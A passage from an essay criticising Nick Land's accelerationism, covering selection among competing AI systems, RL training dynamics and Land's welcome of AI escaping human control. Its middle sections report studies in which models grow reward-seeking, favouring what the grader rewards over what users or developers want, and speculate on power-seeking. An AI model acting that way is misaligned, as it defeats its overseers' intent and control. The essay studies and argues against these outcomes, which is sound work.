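This comes to about 71% after 50 periods and 86% after 100, and keeps rising towards 100%. B's owners did nothing foolish, and the spending looked modest. Land's argument is most persuasive here, because a small difference in growth rates produces an enormous gap if it lasts.

But B keeps growing. After 100 periods it is about 2,200 times its original size, and by then it spends about 44 times its original size on people each period. Losing share harms B only if A can use its greater size to take what B has, or if they compete for something that runs out. This is quite likely where land and energy are limited, but Land's argument depends on it as well as on the difference in growth.

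The result also depends on the equal start. If B began ten times larger than A, A would need about 125 periods to catch up, and for most of that time B would be strong enough to interfere. Bostrom and Yudkowsky took seriously the possibility that the first system able to improve itself would gain a decisive lead. If that happened, its goals would matter far more than how fast it grew compared with rivals that might never exist.

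B also doesn't have to spend a constant fraction. If looking after people takes a fixed amount each period, equal to what B spent in the first, that amount soon becomes trivial beside B's gains. B's growth rate then climbs towards 10%, and A's share levels off at about 56%. In this version B looks after people from the beginning and never falls far behind.

B could also postpone its spending. If it reinvested everything for 100 periods, it would keep pace with A and end up more than six times as large as if it had spent all along. A system that wanted to help people would have the same reason as any other to build up its resources first, as Omohundro's account of basic drives predicts. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), a mathematical study of how selection acts on AI agents, models selection as depending only on what agents do, whatever objectives their designers gave them. This is awkward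 for Land, because competition cannot remove B's kinder purpose while B behaves exactly like A.

But if B postpones spending and the race never ends, it may never find a safe time to start. B could then keep its friendly goals without ever acting on them, and people would get no more from it than from A. They would also need food and somewhere to live while B waited.

*Alignment by Socialization* also brings out Land's assumption that looking after people earns nothing. In a sandbox, a closed environment that rewards only the completed task, selection favours agents that always put the task first. The paper then considers an environment where humans reward the task in some generations and good conduct in others. There, an agent that always chooses the task leaves no copies the first time humans reward conduct. Customers, courts and regulators sometimes reward good conduct too, so B might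 recover what it spends. Land could reply that this lasts only as long as humans control the rewards, and he expects them to lose that control. But he would then be assuming that AI escapes human control, which is what the competition was meant to bring about.

### Could anyone hold selection back?

Land argues more broadly in the post "Hell-Baked" that Darwinian selection has no limits that matter to us. A LessWrong commenter replied that people could in principle decide to prevent it. The commenter's examples were a body whose immune system never lost to an infection and a world government that settled the long-run future of the part of the universe we can reach. The blogger Scott Alexander's better-known reply to Land also relies on a single power strong enough to end the competition.

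The compendium's poster asked how such a body or government would limit evolution, and thought the only alternative to selection was a perfect, lifeless stability. The commenter admitted they couldn't fully explain how it would work, but pointed to the difference between evolution and thought. People can test ideas in their heads and discard the bad ones without dying themselves. A mind, or presumably a society, could keep changing this way without anyone losing a fight for survival.

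The poster then doubted that any values had stayed stable from our australopithecine ancestors to modern people, and asked whether the commenter would want his 1999 self to control his present values. The commenter said that this would be mostly wise, and so would the reverse, as long as both selves were humble about their views.

Multicellular bodies support the commenter's case better than an imaginary immune system does. A cell that divides without restraint can outgrow its neighbours, just as A outgrows B, but bodies have many ways of stopping such cells, and these often work for decades. Cancer shows that they also fail, and they took hundreds of millions of years to evolve, whereas governments have barely begun to coordinate on AI. A government strong enough to stop every dangerous competitor would also be hard to remove if it turned out badly. So Land has good reason to doubt that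 anyone will control the race in time, but not to call control impossible.

### Selection during training

Developers already put AI systems through a kind of selection. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more common. Researchers can therefore measure which traits spread, and some have borrowed the Price equation from evolutionary biology to do it. In its simplest form, which ignores changes that occur during copying, it is

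change in the average trait = Cov(w, z) / average w,

where z is how strongly each variant shows the trait, w is how many copies it leaves, and Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far the two go together. If half a population has some trait and leaves 1.2 copies each, while the other half leaves 1, the trait's share rises from 50% to about 55%.

A trait can spread during training without being rewarded itself. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes an experiment that trained a very simple artificial policy and tracked a trait that played no part in the reward. The trait spread when it happened to accompany high-quality actions and declined when it accompanied bad ones. It could not spread if no action displayed it at the start.

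In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026), Teun van der Weij and six co-authors develop a more general framework for measuring these pressures. They predict that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. An earlier post, *Physics of RL*, uses a toy model to suggest why. An AI can learn a separate skill for each task or learn to work out what the grader rewards. Separate skills may win if there is only one task, but a habit of thinking about the grader can carry over between tasks, so each new kind of task strengthens it. The result depends on how well the habit transfers, and the post describes several of the model's assumptions as unrealistic.

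There is some evidence that the pressure is real. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run and taught each one that its grader rewarded one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions were more likely to do what the grader rewarded. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, goes further and says that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking, meaning that they actively reason about what will score well and act on it. But vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the same test on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect. That was one person's course project on a different model, so it doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it suggests that the outcome depends on the details of training.

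On this evidence, Land is right that selection can give a system motives its makers never chose, and that a goal that looks secure at the start of training may not survive to the end. This is a serious problem for Friendly AI. But the motive that spreads is the one that earns reward from a particular grader, and people choose the graders. Selection also doesn't settle on a single motive. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that the assumptions that make reward-seeking plausible also make a variety of related motives plausible. A model that seeks a high score is much closer to Dewey's oracle, guarding its button, than to a mind that seeks intelligence for its own sake.

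*Physics of RL* comes closest to Land's prediction in a footnote, which says that much of the same reasoning could apply to power-seeking if it led to reward in enough environments. Even then, the model would seek power as a means to something else. Training would favour self-improvement as a final goal only if wanting it for its own sake led to more reward than wanting it because it was useful, but the two would usually lead to the same behaviour.

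## Why Land sides with the escaping intelligence

Land thinks Friendly AI will fail, and he is glad. Expecting it to fail doesn't justify being glad about it, but he gives several reasons for that on his blog. He tends not to distinguish them, although they are independent and some are much better than others.

### Intelligence as the good

Land's most frequent reason is that intelligence is both the source and the measure of value. In "What is Intelligence?" he treats IQ as a rough proxy and looks for a more physical account. Entropy is, loosely, disorder, and things left alone drift towards it because there are far more disordered arrangements than ordered ones. An intelligent system counteracts this drift by correcting its behaviour according to the results and steering its surroundings into states that would hardly ever arise by chance. Land calls this local reduction of entropy "extropy".

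Yudkowsky has measured intelligence in a similar way, in bits. If p is the probability that chance alone would do as well, then

bits = −log₂ p.

The chance of ten tossed coins all landing heads is 1 in 1,024, so someone who can reliably produce ten heads exerts 10 bits of control. Reliably producing ten tails, or any other sequence chosen in advance, also scores 10 bits. The score measures how small the target was, not whether it was worth hitting. A solar system full of thinking machinery and one full of paperclips could get the same score.

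So Land needs another step to get from intelligence to value. He tries to supply it in "Intelligence and the Good", where he says that people who notice their own stupidity can either accept it or try to escape it. He calls even a confused struggle to become more intelligent "immanently 'good'", and says that if it weren't, we might as well give up. The argument is appealing because medicine, law and music all required thought.

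But the argument is about improving oneself, and Land uses it to welcome a replacement. A woman who wants to understand physics doesn't get her wish when a machine in another building understands it. Land would probably say that this separates her too sharply from the machine. He told Monica Sobchak in an October 2025 interview for The Spectator (*In conversation with Nick Land, the ‘father of accelerationism’*) that the human subject is "porous" and that our thoughts don't all begin inside us. That is partly true, since people think with books and with each other. But when someone with a porous mind dies, there is still one fewer mind thinking.

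In "Will-to-Think", Land argues that people already want abstract superhuman intelligence, which he calls Pythia. Whatever we consistently want "leads through Pythia", he says, so Pythia is what we really want. Negarestani replies in Triple Ampersand that he needs oxygen to write, but it doesn't follow that he really wants oxygen and not writing. He traces the mistake to Land's use of the Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, who observed that roundabout methods of production often yield more. A fisherman who first spends a week making a net will catch more fish, but the net is still only a means of catching them.

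Land's definition also leaves out consciousness. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagined a highly advanced technological society in which nobody experiences anything, and compared it to a Disneyland without children. Such a society could have a great deal of extropy. If Land thinks it would be better than a world of less intelligent creatures who enjoy their lives, he needs to explain who it would be better for.

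### Hell and the monkeys

"Hell-Baked" gives a historical reason for siding with the process. Eyes, brains and affection exist because countless creatures with worse ones, or none, died without descendants. Land calls this history "a vast butcher's yard of unbounded carnage" and concludes that everything of value was built in Hell. In his view, mercy only relaxes the selection pressure, and the things that pressure produced then decay. Anyone who values those things should therefore want the pressure to continue, even when it works against us.

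Land is broadly right about where brains came from, but that doesn't oblige anyone to repeat the bad process that produced them, just as surgeons don't call for more wars because they learned a great deal on battlefields.

Selection doesn't reliably favour intelligence either. Negarestani points out in Triple Ampersand that a trait can spread merely by accompanying a useful one. Land's own post "IQ Shredders" weakens his case more. In it he complains that modern cities attract clever people, keep them busy and leave them with few children. The post relies on a disputed view of how heritable intelligence is. But if Land is right, selection is currently working against intelligence among humans, and he objects. He is then judging selection by a standard that didn't come from selection, which he says his opponents can't do.

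Land's contempt for human purposes is clearest in "Romantic Delusion", where he writes that "the organization of society to meet human needs is a degraded perversion". He thinks people left to themselves mostly pursue status and sex. In "Monkey Business", he says capitalism gets their cooperation by passing itself off as a better way to pursue these, while accumulating means for its own sake.

A perversion turns something away from its proper use. People built markets to get things they needed, so if anything has strayed from its original use, it is the economy Land admires. He could fairly reply that a thing's origins don't settle what it is for, but then the fact that accumulation has since taken over doesn't settle it either.

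Land makes the same complaint more moderately in *A Conversation with Nick Land (Part 2)*, an interview with the philosopher Vincent Lê. He objects that governments treat capitalism as a goose that lays golden eggs, and spend the proceeds on social projects instead of reinvesting them. Such spending probably slows capitalism down. Whether that's a waste depends on what the money buys, and someone whose pension it pays for may reasonably think it well spent.

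Lê sees a different underlying motive. In a June 2026 essay for the magazine Aeon, which QOSHE reposted as *The no-human future* (2026), he argues that Land has always wanted to cure human thought of its narcissism, the habit of treating the universe as if it revolved around us. Around 1988 Land expected a revolt against capitalism to do this. By 1993 he had decided that capitalism would do it better, because an artificial superintelligence would show how limited and accidental our minds are.

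This explains how Land could change political sides and keep so much of his philosophy. But it is a poor reason to welcome human extinction. Copernicus's discovery that the Earth is not the centre of the universe hurt nobody, and a superintelligence could presumably humble us while leaving us alive to learn from it. Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023), which calls Land the sharpest thinker of accelerationism, also refers to a Copernican crisis and seeks a moral outlook that can survive it without abandoning human agency.

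### The recent interviews

Land told Sobchak that "The only agency that remains is alignment", by which he meant listening to what is happening and cooperating with it. This reverses how safety researchers use the word, since Land wants people to adapt to the process producing the machines.

It is hard to tell how anyone would act on this. OpenAI's founders said in 2015 that they wanted advanced AI to benefit humanity as a whole, but the company has probably sped AI up more than any admirer of Land, so it is unclear whether they were cooperating or resisting. Compact quotes Land telling the Russian philosopher Aleksandr Dugin that it is heretical to think God's plan could go off course. If he is right, safety researchers must be part of the plan too, and nobody can fail to cooperate with it.

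He also told Sobchak, "The acceleration isn't progress. It's a kind of entropy with speed attached." This is odd, because Land defines intelligence as the reduction of entropy. But he seems to have had politics in mind, and the two statements can be consistent. A refrigerator cools its inside by heating the kitchen, and the machines might likewise become more ordered while the society around them falls apart. Land's account gives the people living in that society little reason to side with the machines.

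Land feels vindicated about technology. He told Compact that large language models had brought "a sort of eschatological moment of triumphant liberal technology". "Eschatological" means concerning the end of the world or of history, and by "liberal" he means free of central command. He connects the models with Adam Smith's invisible hand and calls the general idea of order with nobody at the top the "Empty Summit".

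This is a fair description of the inside of a neural network, where no central rulebook decides what the model will write. But it describes the industry badly, because companies and their boards control the models. Few organisations can afford the huge data centres needed to train a leading model, and the company that owns the model then trains it further to behave as the company wants.

Land's political predictions have fared less well. In the 2010s he dismissed elections and hoped that people like him would leave existing states behind. Since then, something resembling the old neoreactionary coalition has come close to power in Washington through an election. Land admitted to Compact that this wasn't the near future he had been seeing, and that he was starting over. He had also been wrong in 1995, when he told The Guardian that the signs pointed to a really big upheaval in 1996. During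 his blog years, politics seemed to him to be destroying capitalism, but after language models arrived he told Lê that his despair had been "a bit overstated".

Through all this, Land has kept the idea of a process that arrives from the future. In 1993 he described it with the plots of science fiction films, and he now calls it providence. Compact treats this as the same idea in new language, which is mostly right. But an invasion from the future is bad for the people invaded, whereas providence is supposed to be good. Christians trust God's plan because they believe God is good. Land keeps the idea of a plan and says that God works through the devil, but he doesn't explain why the result should be good for anyone.

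In his 2026 conversation with John Michael Greer, an American occultist who expects industrial civilisation to decline over centuries, Land leaves little room for steering events. According to Book Summaries' *Nick Land and John Michael Greer in Conversation* (2026), an unsigned summary, Land holds that acceleration has left regulators and society no time to respond. Greer thinks the West fixed its course around 1980. Despite their opposite theories, they give nearly the same advice, which is to navigate events because nobody can direct them any more.

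But a navigator who can't control the wind can still choose a course that avoids the rocks, and much safety work is closer to choosing a course than to controlling the wind. Greer also said he could think of societies that had run themselves off a cliff, but none that had run straight to utopia. Land wouldn't necessarily disagree, since he finds the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who looks forward to a technological paradise, far too optimistic.

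### Can anyone take the other side?

Negarestani's main objection in Triple Ampersand is that winning doesn't justify the winner. All patients die eventually, and nobody thinks this refutes medicine.

Lê has defended Land by saying that "only time will tell", since superior intelligences will filter out our mistaken ideals better than argument could. Negarestani answers that anyone who says this is giving a reason to trust time, and so is still relying on argument. Time is also an unreliable filter, since the great majority of ancient Greek plays have been lost, presumably for reasons other than their quality.

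Land's remarks show that he takes a side, though he might say that he isn't endorsing anything. When Lê complained that academics always ask whether he is for acceleration, and called the question beside the point for critical philosophy, Land replied, "Totally." But earlier in the same conversation Land had said that he loves Deleuze and Guattari insofar as they are accelerationists, and he went on to say that Chinese dominance would be a bad outcome from the point of view of capital's escape.

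It is also unclear what taking a side could achieve. Ray Brassier, who co-edited Land's essays, argued at a London conference in 2010 that Land had eliminated the human agent and so had nobody left to carry out his programme of intensification. If people have no agency, urging them to speed things up is as pointless as urging them to slow things down. In *The AI Trilemma*, jamie247 describes a related problem with three beliefs that nobody can consistently hold together: that the AI future is inevitable, that a superintelligence has already created our world, and that human decisions are decisive.

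The closest Land comes to a reply is theological. He told Lê that Calvinists faced this problem long ago, since they believed both that God had ordained everything and that people were responsible for what they did. He says they never solved it but didn't give up on agency either. To people inside history, the future looks open and the plan might fail, but this makes no sense from God's point of view. Land thinks God's point of view is the stronger one, and he would start from it and treat agency as the difficult part.

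This is a respectable answer to the charge of incoherence, since many other philosophers also think people can act freely in a determined world. But it doesn't give anyone else a reason to side with Land. Calvin taught that wicked people carry out God's will and are still guilty of what they do. By the same reasoning, someone could accept that superintelligence is ordained and still think it wrong to help build it.

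Lê suggests a compromise in which capitalism is a track that nobody can leave, but politics can change the speed. He compares politics to a Friendly AI project, in which communism, fascism and social democracy are different attempts to control or abolish capitalism. Land agrees that AI safety and anti-capitalism are at least "strongly analogous", and says Lê has "got it exactly right" about the compromise.

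But Land had just given evidence that capitalism can be held back for a very long time. He said that the Chinese were "stupendously good at stopping capitalism happening", and that it took a century of humiliation by foreign powers to release it. He fears that China would contain it again if the West collapsed and stopped providing competition. This is quite a change for a writer who used to present China as the future arriving early. It also makes the process seem much less like providence. If a government without serious rivals could hold capitalism back, then whether it escapes depends on politics, and trying to contain it isn't necessarily futile.

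### The same diagnosis from the other side

Scott Alexander accepts much of what Land says about competition. In "Meditations on Moloch" (2014) he imagines a lake with a thousand fish farms, each earning $1,000 a month before pollution. Each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so together they wipe out all their profits. A filter costs $300 a month. If everyone runs one, everyone earns $700. But an owner who switches his filter off earns $999, while the others drop to $699. Every owner has the same incentive to do this, and if they all do, profits fall back to zero.

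Alexander calls this kind of trap Moloch, after the devouring god in Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl". He thinks it explains arms races and many other things that nearly everyone dislikes but no one can stop alone.

Land describes the origin of capitalism in almost the same way. He told Lê that the city states of northern Italy couldn't agree on what they wanted, so an engineer whom one city turned away could sell his invention to its rival. In his account, capitalism has depended on such failures to coordinate ever since. Alexander wants people to escape the trap, whereas Land wants it to keep working. But the lake also shows a risk in Land's position. The owners ruin it without getting better or cleverer fish farms, so competition can destroy the resources that an escaping intelligence would need.

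Alexander concludes that only something stronger than the competition can end it, and he hopes for a superintelligence that shares human values. He concedes that we would be "super-doomed" if several systems were likely to take off at once. He was counting on one system improving so quickly that it left all the others behind. That assumption is less safe than it was in 2014, because several companies are now building advanced systems in parallel.

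A more recent forum essay on AI safety uses Land's name Pythia for what its author most wants to prevent, an extremely intelligent system that values only its own growth. The author takes the milder reading of Land's invasion from the future, in which predictions of the future affect the present without time travel, and expects systems that seek power to gain it. The author thinks current safety methods are wildly insufficient but that Pythia is probably avoidable, because a powerful system could check itself for changes in its values and restore an earlier version if it found any.

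This account of prediction turns Land's favourite idea, that the future affects the present, into an argument against him. In the essay's example, someone expects to regret a second packet of crisps and puts it out of reach, so the prediction affects the present by leading them to prevent what they predicted. If people can foresee Pythia clearly enough to build it, they can also try to stop it, as the author is doing.

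### Land's admirers in Silicon Valley

The investor Marc Andreessen lists Land among the "patron saints" of his techno-optimism. In October 2025 his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, released Dell, Boyle and colleagues' *Monitoring the Situation #3* (2025), a podcast episode that introduces Land as "Silicon Valley's favorite Dark Enlightenment philosopher". Around the same time, a guest on Tucker Carlson's show claimed that Land's occult ideas were driving the AI boom. Land told Compact that he had "no idea" how much influence he had in the industry and wasn't in regular contact with anyone there. He added that the story had things backwards, since the ideas were coming back to us from the future.

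Investors' praise for Land is weak evidence that they share his view. In the Aeon essay that QOSHE reposted, Lê contrasts Land with Andreessen and the "effective accelerationists", a movement that two pseudonymous Twitter users started in 2022. Its members expect unrestricted competition and new technology to solve poverty, war and climate change. Andreessen writes in his manifesto that the techno-capital machine "may be the most pro-human thing there is" and that all the machines work for us. Land does not share these expectations. In *Nick Land the dark magus of AI*, Matthew d’Ancona writes that in Land's theory, humans in the future are more irrelevant than subordinate.

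Lê also distinguishes Land's philosophy from the "accelerationism" of white supremacist terrorists, who want to collapse society and build an ethnostate in its place. Both the terrorists and the techno-optimists expect some group of people to inherit the future, whereas on Lê's reading Land expects no group to.

Andreessen's version treats machines as if they already work for us by nature. Land's argument should worry him here, because capable machines will go on working for us only if somebody gives them suitable goals or keeps them under control. Andreessen therefore needs something like Friendly AI to succeed, but Land, whom he has named as a patron saint, hopes it will fail.
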